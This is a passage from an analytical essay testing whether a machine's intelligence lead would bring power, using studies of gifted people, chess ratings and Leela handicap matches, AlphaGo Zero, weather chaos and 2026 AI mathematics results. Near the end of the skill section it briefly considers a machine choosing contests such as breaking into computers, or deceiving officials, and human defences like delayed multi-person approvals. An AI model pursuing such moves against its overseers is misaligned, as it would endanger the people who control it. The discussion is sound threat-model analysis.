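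The figures also don't show how much of the success was due to ability. Children who enter a talent search may have ambitious parents, and a high score can bring them extra teaching. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, a review of the research, reports similar findings in random samples of gifted people. Selection into talent searches is therefore less likely to explain the results, but the random samples don't separate ability from family background.

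The same review repeats an estimate that about 100 scientists have saved more than 5.5 billion lives, through discoveries such as penicillin and the chlorination of water. If this is right, a few people can have enormous effects. But the estimate credits each scientist with the later work of engineers, drug companies and nurses, and someone else might have made the same discovery within a few years. The estimate also doesn't show that these scientists were more intelligent than their colleagues.

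### Top earners in Sweden, Finland and Norway

Another approach is to start with successful people and ask how able they are. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) did this with Swedish military records. Nearly all Swedish men of the relevant ages took a cognitive ability test at 18 or 19, scored from 1 to 9. The researchers compared the scores of about 59,000 men with their average wages over eleven years around age 40. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of about 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages.

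Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that people with extraordinary wages are no "more deserving" than people who earn half as much. They attribute the plateau in cognitive ability among top earners largely to luck and family background. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the mathematical model behind the idea, which Denrell and Liu published in 2012. In the model, each success makes the next one more likely, so an early lucky break can grow into an outstanding career. Moderately able people are far more common than brilliant ones, so most extreme successes go to moderately able people who are very lucky.

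A plateau like this can appear even when ability helps at every level. Suppose a society has 100 brilliant people and 10,000 fairly able ones. Good jobs go to 30 percent of the brilliant people and 3 percent of the fairly able, so 30 of the 330 people in good jobs are brilliant, or about 9 percent. Extraordinary jobs depend more on luck. They go to 2 percent of the brilliant people and 1 percent of the fairly able, so only 2 of the 102 people in them are brilliant, or about 2 percent. Average ability is lower in the extraordinary jobs, even though a brilliant person is twice as likely as a fairly able one to get one. The Swedish result is evidence that a huge salary is a poor sign of huge ability, but it isn't evidence that extra ability is useless.

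Other researchers soon questioned whether the plateau exists outside Sweden. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) used similar records for Finnish men. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish results resemble the Swedish ones, but in Finland average ability rises faster and faster towards the top. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings scored on average at about the 60th percentile in the test, men at the 90th percentile of earnings at about the 68th, and the top 1 percent at the 80th. In a later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö studied more than 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway. In both countries the relationship between ability and earnings was steepest at the top.

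Terviö calls the difference from Sweden a mystery. He suggests that the countries may differ in how they count business owners' income as earnings, or that Sweden's future top earners were less motivated when they took the test. According to Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023), the Swedish top 1 percent is only about 590 men, and wages may be a poor measure of success for people who live on business profits. The University of Amsterdam (2023) acknowledges that the Swedish research covers only men, one country and cognitive skills, so other abilities may still distinguish the highest earners.

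The results from the three countries are more alike than the headlines suggest. In all of them, the top 1 percent of earners are bright on average but not brilliant. The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes for Marginal Revolution, sees the Finnish and Norwegian results as support for his view that the very top performers in almost any field are "extremely smart". But the top 1 percent of earners in those two countries score only about one standard deviation above men with median earnings. Cowen may be right about a much smaller elite, but these tests can't show it. The highest of the nine Finnish scores was meant to start at an IQ equivalent of about 126, so a good engineering student and an Einstein would get the same score. Even so, only 29 percent of the top earners got it.

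Ability may matter more for inventing things than for earning money. In research on Finnish patents by Aghion and colleagues, cited by Terviö, about 7 percent of men with the highest score for visual reasoning became inventors, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those who scored below the median. Most of the highest scorers still did not become inventors. Invention is more relevant to machines than salary is, because people who fear superintelligence mostly fear what it could discover or build.

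### Why the results stop at the human range

These studies can't show what a mind far outside the human range could do, because nobody in them has the advantages such a mind might have. The people studied differ in ability, but each has one body, needs sleep and works for perhaps forty years. None can think a thousand times faster than a colleague or make copies of themselves.

The outcomes the researchers measure also wouldn't show the full effect of a much greater mind. The share of people with a doctorate can't rise above 100 percent, and a mind that could do a decade of a university's research in one afternoon would count as one more person with a doctorate.

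Gifted people also have many similarly gifted rivals. About 250,000 people alive should have an IQ above 160. A brilliant banker competes with other brilliant bankers, and a brilliant criminal may face a brilliant detective. A machine far above the human range would have no human equals, although it might have equals among other machines.

This uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Lubinski and Benbow found that ability still matters within the top 1 percent, but it may not keep mattering at ten times the distance from the average. Even if the Swedish plateau is real, a machine might not reach one.

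### From the village idiot to Einstein

How much we can learn from gifted people depends on how much of the range of possible minds humans cover. On his blog, Slate Star Codex, Alexander discusses Yudkowsky's view that a "village idiot" and Einstein should be almost touching on a line that also includes a mouse and a chimpanzee, because the two humans' brains are so similar compared with a mouse's. People tend to picture all four spaced fairly evenly. If Yudkowsky is right, AI progress could be very surprising. Machines that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might reach the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

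Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, thinks this inference from similar brains to rapid progress is wrong. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one might have a broken fuel tank that is easy to repair. But it already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one, so somebody who has built a slow car from scratch can't conclude that theirs will soon be fast too. Similarly, the least able humans may be damaged copies of a very good design. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living person's, yet computers reached the ability of a dead person long ago and did not then quickly overtake living people.

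Harmful mutations could produce large differences between copies of one design. Suppose each child inherits an average of one new harmful mutation, and natural selection removes 1 percent of the old ones each generation. The number per person then settles at about 100, where gains and losses balance. By chance, some people carry 85 and others 115, and if the mutations affect the brain, these people will differ in ability. In this invented example, the spread depends on mutation and selection, not on how hard it would be to design a better brain.

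Grace and Yudkowsky agree that humans share a design. Her argument therefore doesn't weaken his reply to Chollet, that the best humans aren't the limit of what is possible. But it undermines his forecast that a machine would go from the village idiot's level to Einstein's almost at once.

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, partly because of Go. In 1997 the best Go program needed a large handicap to beat an 11-year-old, and in 2016 a program beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. But Grace had collected data on how long machines took to cross the human range in several fields, and chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved gradually until a final leap.

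Alexander considers several explanations, including Grace's, but he thinks that one doesn't explain why the gap between a mouse and an average person isn't vastly larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. Another is that human brains did not evolve for chess, so weak players might use very little of their brain's power and masters much more. He compares the brain to an expensive computer that a child is allowed to use only for Minecraft, so she has to build a slow calculator out of the game's blocks. This explanation would not account for the wide range of driving ability, because driving relies on vision and movement, which brains do best. In 2017, when Alexander was writing, self-driving cars still seemed to be stuck between the worst and the best human drivers.

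A machine might also be what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a strange intelligence, with strengths and weaknesses that happen to average out within the human range. Alexander finds it surprising that this would happen so often. Several of his readers reply that people only bother to compare themselves with machines when the contest is close, so nobody holds a competition between humans and computers in adding up spreadsheets, for example. But another reader points out that this doesn't explain why machines take so long to cross the human range.

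Alexander thinks the best explanation is that the human range really is wide. In one sample of 46 men, brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450, while the smallest was only 550 cubic centimetres larger than a big chimpanzee's brain. Whales vary in size by more than the weight of an elephant, and he suggests that humans could be to intelligence what whales are to size. He is far from certain about this. Brain volume is a weak guide to intelligence among humans, so comparing brain volumes doesn't tell us much.

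The chess data can't settle how wide the human range is, because the time machines took to cross it also depends on how fast they improved. Computers in the 1960s were slow and chess programmers were few, so even a narrow range might have taken decades to cross. To learn whether the range is wide compared with the gap between chimpanzees and humans, we would also need to know how long machines took to cross that gap, which chess can't measure because chimpanzees don't play it.

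### What the width means for the species analogy

Alexander has invented two scales of intelligence. The human range is narrow on the one he prefers in his *Superintelligence FAQ* and wide on his "Zoological IQ" scale from Slate Star Codex.

| | Narrow human range | Wide human range |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 60 | 20 |
| Average human | 98 | 100 |
| Einstein | 100 | 200 |
| Average human's lead over a chimpanzee | 38 | 80 |
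| Einstein's lead over the average human | 2 | 100 |
| Score of a machine as far above the average human as that human is above a chimpanzee | 136 | 180 |

On the wide scale, Einstein is further above the average human than the average human is above a chimpanzee. But he didn't dominate anyone. When he worried about atomic weapons in 1939, the best he could do was sign a letter to President Roosevelt, and the US Army later refused him clearance to work on the bomb. If the human range is this wide, premise 4 is false as stated, because a gap as large as the one between humans and apes has not given the smarter side power over the other. A defender of the analogy could answer that Einstein was alone, did not seek power and could not copy himself. But then the machine's power would come partly from numbers and motives, not just from the size of the gap.

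However, a wide human range makes premise 3 more plausible. Alexander reasons that if the range is wide, intelligence must be easy to increase once a good design exists. Yudkowsky reasons similarly from the growth of the human brain. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was hard to invent but easy to make larger by adding more hydrogen. A machine could then far surpass people, even if it took a long time to cross the human range.

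On the narrow scale, gifted people barely test premise 4. A machine as far above us as we are above chimpanzees would have a lead nineteen times as large as Einstein's, so we could infer little about it from his lack of power. Humans and apes would remain the main example of the effects of such a large gap.

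## Chess, Go and weather forecasting: what extra skill buys

Chess measures the value of skill better than careers do, because careers also depend on luck, family and health. Both chess players start with equal forces and see the whole board, so their results over many games show how much the better player's skill helps.

### How ratings work

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the system that chess federations use to rate players. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player is *D* points ahead, the weaker player's expected score is

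E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For a lead of 700 points, 10^1.75 is about 56, so the weaker player can expect 1/57, or about 1.7 percent. In a hundred games, three or four draws would be enough to reach that score.

| Lead in points | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 700 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

After each game, a top player's rating changes by 10 times the difference between the actual and the expected score. A player rated 700 points above an opponent therefore gains less than 0.2 points for a win and loses 4.8 for a draw. The International Chess Federation, FIDE, used to treat every gap above 400 points as 400, so top players could gain 0.8 points for each win over a much weaker opponent. Sportal.bg's *Винсент Каймер за първи път влезе в топ 5 на световната ранглиста* (2025) reports that FIDE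 ended this in 2025. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura then scored 5.5 out of 6 at a tournament in Canada and lost 3.4 rating points.

Ratings are estimates and can lag behind a player's real strength. FIDE (2026) reports that the Indian player Deekshitha Modipalli gained 297 points in a single rating list. Big upsets also happen. ChessBase's *Greatest Olympiad Underdogs* (2026) includes a game between players almost 600 points apart, in which a winning advantage disappeared after one oversight. The formula gives the weaker player an expected score of about 3 percent in such a game, so a few surprises of this size are normal in a large tournament.

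### How much room is left above the champion

Magnus Carlsen leads FIDE's December 2026 list with a rating of 2804, and Fabiano Caruana and Nakamura follow with 2792, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). Chess programs, known as engines, have much higher ratings. CCRL (2026), a group that tests engines against each other, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in its May list for fast games. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4103, but in a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

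We can't subtract Carlsen's rating from either of these. Adding 500 points to every rating on a list wouldn't change its predictions, so two lists are comparable only if the players on one often play those on the other. Engines and top humans hardly ever play each other on equal terms.

Vinding uses ratings to argue that, at least in chess, human ability varies widely and there is little room above the best players. He puts a beginner at about 300 and Carlsen's highest rating at 2882, and cites estimates of about 3600 for perfect play. On these figures, the best human is about 700 points below perfect play and almost 2,600 points above a beginner.

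The estimate for perfect play is shaky. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), an online discussion, the grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman says he is pretty sure that one current program would win every game against any human, except perhaps for a draw in many thousands. One draw in 5,000 games would give the human an expected score of 0.01 percent, which corresponds to a rating gap of 1,600 points. Kaufman is guessing, because such draws are too rare to observe, but if he is right, existing engines are more than twice as far above the champion as Vinding's perfect player.

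The skill gap that a rating point represents also depends on what counts as a game. Suppose Ann is 100 points ahead of Bob and they never draw, so she wins 64 percent of their games. If they counted a best-of-nine match as a single game, she would win 81 percent of the time, and the formula would put her about 250 points ahead. Her skill would be the same, but luck would affect the result less over the longer contest. Changing what counts as a game doesn't alone undermine Vinding's comparison, because it stretches both of his distances by about the same factor.

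Draws are a bigger problem for him, since they compress the top of the rating scale more than the bottom. *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026) gives results for a January 2026 version of Stockfish in 27,000 games against other engines. It won 8,937 games, lost 1,358 and drew 16,705. It won more than six games for each one it lost, but it scored only 64 percent, equivalent to a rating lead of 100 points. Counting only the decisive games, the lead would be about 330. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, even a perfect player could gain few points against strong engines, however much better it understood the game.

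Vinding's 700 points would also be enough for near-total dominance. By the formula, a beginner would score about one point against Carlsen in 2.9 million games, and Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against a perfect player. The beginner's rating gap is more than three times as large, but Carlsen would also lose practically every match, even though he is close to the best possible level.

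### Starting without a knight or a rook

Ordinary games can't show how far engines are ahead of people, because an engine that wins every game can't score any higher. Handicap matches, in which the engine starts without one of its pieces, are more informative. Textbooks value a knight at three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine. Between two strong humans, an extra knight at the start is normally enough to win.

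Leela, the free engine of the Leela Chess Zero project, has played many of the recent handicap matches. In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means the human had three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move.

| Date | Leela started without | Opponent | Opponent's time | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | a knight | David Navara | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 3–7 |
| December 2024 | a knight | Awonder Liang | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
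| January 2025 | a knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | a knight | Fabiano Caruana | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5–0.5 |
| May 2025 | a knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | a rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | a rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | its queen, for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

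Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) notes that Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings. Navara played against an ordinary version of Leela, while Liang, nine months later, faced a network the developers had trained for handicap games. That network also beat grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws, in somewhat slower games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). The missing knight was as large a handicap as before, but better training more than made up for it.

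The trained network often plays moves that would be bad against a perfect opponent. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random breaks even in the long run against any opponent. But if an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. That is better than playing at random until the opponent notices and switches to scissors. Similarly, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in handicap games, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if that means sacrificing more pawns. Skill at giving fallible opponents chances to go wrong is therefore part of what makes up for the missing piece.

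Thinking time matters too. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman's report that Benjamin narrowly won, with two wins, one loss and five draws. Benjamin, a former United States champion, was rated only 2473, but he had at least an hour for each game. Later in the same discussion, Kaufman reports that Caruana, then second in the world, lost heavily in fast games. Leela took only a second or two per move against Benjamin, so the match doesn't show what it could have done with an hour of its own.

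In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) writes that Nakamura had expected the extra rook to help him more than it did. Kaufman also explains that one of the engine's methods is to avoid even exchanges, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4.

The players in Jerusalem were weaker, with an average rating of 2166, but they had an hour and a half each. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that in the 31 games they played with an extra rook, they won 5 and drew 8. Every human winner scored at least 97 percent on a website's measure of accuracy, which compares a player's moves with an engine's. From these results, the report estimates that in slow games Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 who had an extra rook, or one rated about 2600 who had an extra knight. By the Elo formula, Carlsen, rated 2804,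 would then score about 76 percent with an extra knight.

In 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong player to beat Leela over a series of fast games in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Xiong finished ahead. People involved in the project supplied most of these reports, but the games are public and anyone can replay them.

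In fast games, a far better chess player can start without a rook and still beat nearly everyone. The handicap must be much smaller when a strong human has an hour to think, and a top grandmaster with an extra knight would probably win. So people can defend themselves against a far better player if they start with more and have time to use it. In a conflict with a machine, they would at first hold nearly all the weapons, factories and money, which is a much bigger head start than a rook. Unlike chess pieces, though, people can change sides, as they did when Cortés recruited most of his army from his enemy's neighbours.

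### AlphaGo Zero

Leela's designers borrowed their method from AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Google's DeepMind laboratory presented in 2017. The earlier AlphaGo first learned from a large collection of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, initially at random.

The program's neural network estimates how promising each move in a position is and who will win. A search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its move estimates come closer to the search's choices and its forecasts of the winner come closer to the actual result. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

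AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, about 19 every second. A person who played five games a day for sixty years would play only about 110,000. AlphaGo Zero then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The Elo formula can't convert a perfect score into a rating lead, but a player with a 600-point lead has about a 97 percent chance of winning each game and would win all 100 only about one time in twenty, so the lead was probably larger than that. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program, which implies a lead of about 360 points.

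Human Go players learn from teachers and from centuries of recorded games. AlphaGo Zero shows that in at least one difficult field, a machine can surpass people without using what they have learned about it. Focus' *Як комп'ютери перемогли людей і чому українські шахісти увійшли в цю історію* describes how DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same method to learn chess in a few hours and beat Stockfish. Like AlphaGo Zero, it started with only the rules. Both programs still depended on human culture, because their designers drew on decades of research into search and neural networks.

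Go was an unusually favourable case. The rules are the same in every game, so a computer can work out exactly what position a move leads to, with almost no computation, and can determine for certain who won. A machine learning chemistry in the same way would need a simulated laboratory, and wherever the simulation was wrong, it would learn about reactions that don't happen in reality.

Even in Go, a program that learns by playing itself can have serious weaknesses. KataGo, a later program, also learned this way and reached superhuman strength. In 2022 researchers trained another program to find ways to beat it, and the amateur Kellin Pelrine then used one of that program's tactics to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo. He slowly surrounded a group of KataGo's stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board. So a machine can be much better than the world champion on average and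 still lose to an amateur who knows its weak point. But the other program needed a great many games against KataGo to find the tactic, and people might not get a second chance against a hostile machine.

Working together doesn't necessarily close a gap in skill either. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky cites a 1999 game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with advice from four strong young players. Yudkowsky concludes that human minds combine inefficiently because speech is slow. But one game is weak evidence, and the crowd had to argue about its plans in public, where Kasparov could read them. A few grandmasters working in private might have done better.

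### Games that a weaker player need not lose

In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned to block threats and choose the right squares early on can't lose, even to the most intelligent player possible. The child doesn't have to understand anything else about the opponent.

A team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved in 2007, after many years of computation, that draughts is also a draw with perfect play. No human can memorise that proof, but Marion Tinsley, the best human player, came close to perfect play without it. In 1992 he beat Schaeffer's program Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws, although the program could calculate far more moves. Chess still has no such proof. But Focus mentions that computers have tables that give perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, so nobody will ever play those positions better than the tables do.

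A theoretical draw helps the weaker player only if they can find the right moves. If chess is a draw with perfect play, a human could in principle always draw against Stockfish, but nobody can do so reliably. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can find the right moves, so even a superintelligence could do no better than draw.

### Why better forecasts run out

Weather forecasters have no opponent, but they are limited by chaos, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one.

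Suppose that errors double every τ days. A measurement error *e* then grows to *e* × 2^(t/τ) after *t* days. If a forecast is useless once its error reaches size *L*, it lasts for

T = τ log₂(L / e)

days. With τ = 2, measurements twice as accurate extend the forecast by two days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate extend it by about 20 days, because 1,000 is about 2^10. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days. Accuracy has to multiply for the forecast to gain a fixed number of days.

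Real weather is less generous, because errors in small features, such as a single cloud, grow much faster than errors in large ones. Suppose that measuring large storms well gives five days of useful forecasts, measuring smaller features adds three days, and each finer level of detail adds 60 percent as much as the one before. The total is

5 + 3 + 1.8 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.6) = 12.5 days

however fine the measurements become. These numbers are invented, but in 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere might have a fixed limit of this kind. Meteorologists often put it at about two weeks for day-to-day weather.

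The limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast is not certain. Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of an AI weather model, and its forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. But they could make these adjustments only because they already knew what weather had followed, and models of this kind may underestimate how fast very small errors grow.

Forecasts have improved by about one day per decade, so a five-day forecast now is roughly as good as a four-day forecast was ten years ago. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its older model. The centre reported that the AI model was up to 20 percent better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy. Most of this is a quantitative advantage in energy use and speed, and still no one can predict whether it will rain on a particular street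 three months from now.

A superintelligence would presumably face the same limit, so any plan that depended on a long-range weather forecast would be a gamble for it too. It could still choose a plan that worked in any weather, or keep correcting its course, since a chaotic system can sometimes be controlled even when it can't be predicted far ahead. A broom balanced upright on a palm is unstable, and nobody could predict which way it would fall a minute later, but a person can keep it upright by moving the hand. In the 1980s NASA engineers even used the instability of paths near the Earth and Moon to send a spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel.

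### What decides how much skill is worth

The effect of a given lead in skill depends on the task.

| Feature of the task | Extra skill brings more when | Extra skill brings less when |
|---|---|---|
| Room for improvement | the weaker side makes many costly mistakes | the weaker side can already play almost perfectly |
| Starting resources | the sides start roughly equal | the weaker side has a large head start and can keep it |
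| Time | the weaker side has to answer quickly | it can think, check and ask for help |
| Practice | attempts are fast, cheap and easy to score | each attempt takes years or has an unclear result |
| Growth of errors | the abler side can keep correcting its course | it has to predict far ahead and then wait |

Most important human activities combine features from both columns. Skill usually helps less in war than in chess, because generals don't know where all the enemy's forces are and can't practise the same war a million times. But it may also help more, since a clever general can change the rules by inventing a weapon or finding an ally. Both sides can also lose a war, which can't happen in chess.

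A machine could choose to compete with people only at tasks where its skill counted most. Breaking into computers is one such task, because an attacker with a copy of the target's software can practise on it for as long as necessary, and the attack may be over before the defenders notice. People can make skill count for less by making contests slower and simpler, for example by requiring several officials to approve any large payment in person and after a week's delay. The machine could not then win just by thinking faster, though it might still deceive the officials.

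## AI systems in 2025 and 2026: results in mathematics and effects elsewhere

By 2026, people could use actual AI systems to judge what a very capable machine might do, rather than guessing from apes, conquerors and chess players. The best systems beat most people at many kinds of reasoning and were solving mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for decades. Premise 4 of the species analogy is that a large lead in intelligence brings power in general. If so, these systems should also be having large effects outside mathematics, but so far those effects have been much more mixed.

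### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

AI companies announce the problems their systems solve but seldom the ones they fail to solve, so announcements don't show how often the systems succeed. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test with a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget. The problems come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed many hundreds before he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom's website catalogues 1,217 of them, of which 652 were still open, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom chose 68 that he considered both important and difficult. Each would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person solved it.

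Five AI models had one attempt at each problem, with up to 72 hours and $300 worth of computing. They had no internet access but could search a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. They had to write every proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with more money, and it solved three more. But 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed.

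The original run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so each of the three extra solutions cost about $67,000. This looks like diminishing returns on computing, although some of the money went to solving the same problems again.

One of the extra solutions answers a question that Erdős first asked in 1931. He wanted to know how small the largest number can be in a set of whole numbers where no two different selections have the same sum. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both have this property. Erdős suspected that, in a set of *n* numbers, the largest must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. The ratio of the largest number to 2^*n* is 8/16 for the first set and 7/16 for the second, and mathematicians had found large sets for which it is about 0.22. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture by showing that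 the ratio can be as small as anyone likes.

The test may underrate the models, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An earlier OpenAI proof about another Erdős problem filled 18 pages, but the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mostly to prove a known result that the original could cite. The test also does not measure the ability to find good questions, which many mathematicians consider harder than answering them.

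### A short formula that everyone had missed

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture, open for 87 years, was false. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*).

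The conjecture concerns maps that move each point in space to another by formulas built from addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near a point. If the determinant isn't zero there, we can undo the map for nearby points. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of the same kind undoes the original everywhere.

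Alpöge's map starts with a point (*x*, *y*, *z*). With *u* = 1 + *xy*, the coordinates of the new point are

u³z + y²u(3u + 1)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere. But the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Someone who knows only the new point can't tell which of the three it came from, so no map can undo this one.

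Anybody who remembers school algebra can check the three points in a few minutes. The determinant takes longer to check. Ramos and his co-authors verified the example with a proof-checking program, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several other mathematicians have checked it too. People could therefore understand the answer, but nobody had found it in 87 years.

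Speed alone probably doesn't explain how the machine found it. A map of this complexity has up to 360 coefficients. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 maps, far too many for any computer to try. Something had to guide the search towards promising formulas. The example doesn't show whether that guidance was beyond human ability, since a mathematician might have had the same idea the following year.

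### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes them as a broad range of new results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups of related results. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 percent of the problems. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant, or lower, because some of those results may be wrong.

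OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated the argument in one manuscript, and that the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure in late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions contain errors, possibly serious ones.

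OpenAI's account of how it got the results is harder to check. It said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, a program that works through a task by itself. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can repeat the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

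New claims kept arriving faster than people could review them. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 47-year-old conjecture about which calculations are inherently slow. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that three independent checking programs accepted Anthropic's proof, but nobody had yet documented a full review by human mathematicians.

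### Can experts follow the results?

The Jacobian formula is three lines long, but most of the new proofs are much harder to read. Bloom worked through Astra's answer to Erdős's 1931 question and found it more natural after restating it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that the Lean proofs are correct but say mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" them.

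Reactions to the October manuscripts varied. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper about one of his favourite problems. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University as saying that he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the manuscripts he saw cited other people's work better than earlier AI papers did.

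A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that smooth motion can break down in a finite time. The company supplied both a written proof and a computer-checked version in Lean, but a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the two don't match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. But mathematicians who study the paper may be learning a different argument from the one the computer checked.

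The hardest case so far is a proof about Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. It covers one of the two parts of another million-dollar problem. OpenAI's model produced a 1,147-page written proof, which the company did not publish, and about a million lines of Lean. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean version addressed the right question and accepted it in November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

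These physicists accepted a result whose proof they could not fully follow. But they understood the question, knew what the answer meant, and had good reason to trust it, unlike apes watching surveyors. People have also written nearly unreadable proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted a proof about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for years and could report only that they were 99 percent certain it was right.

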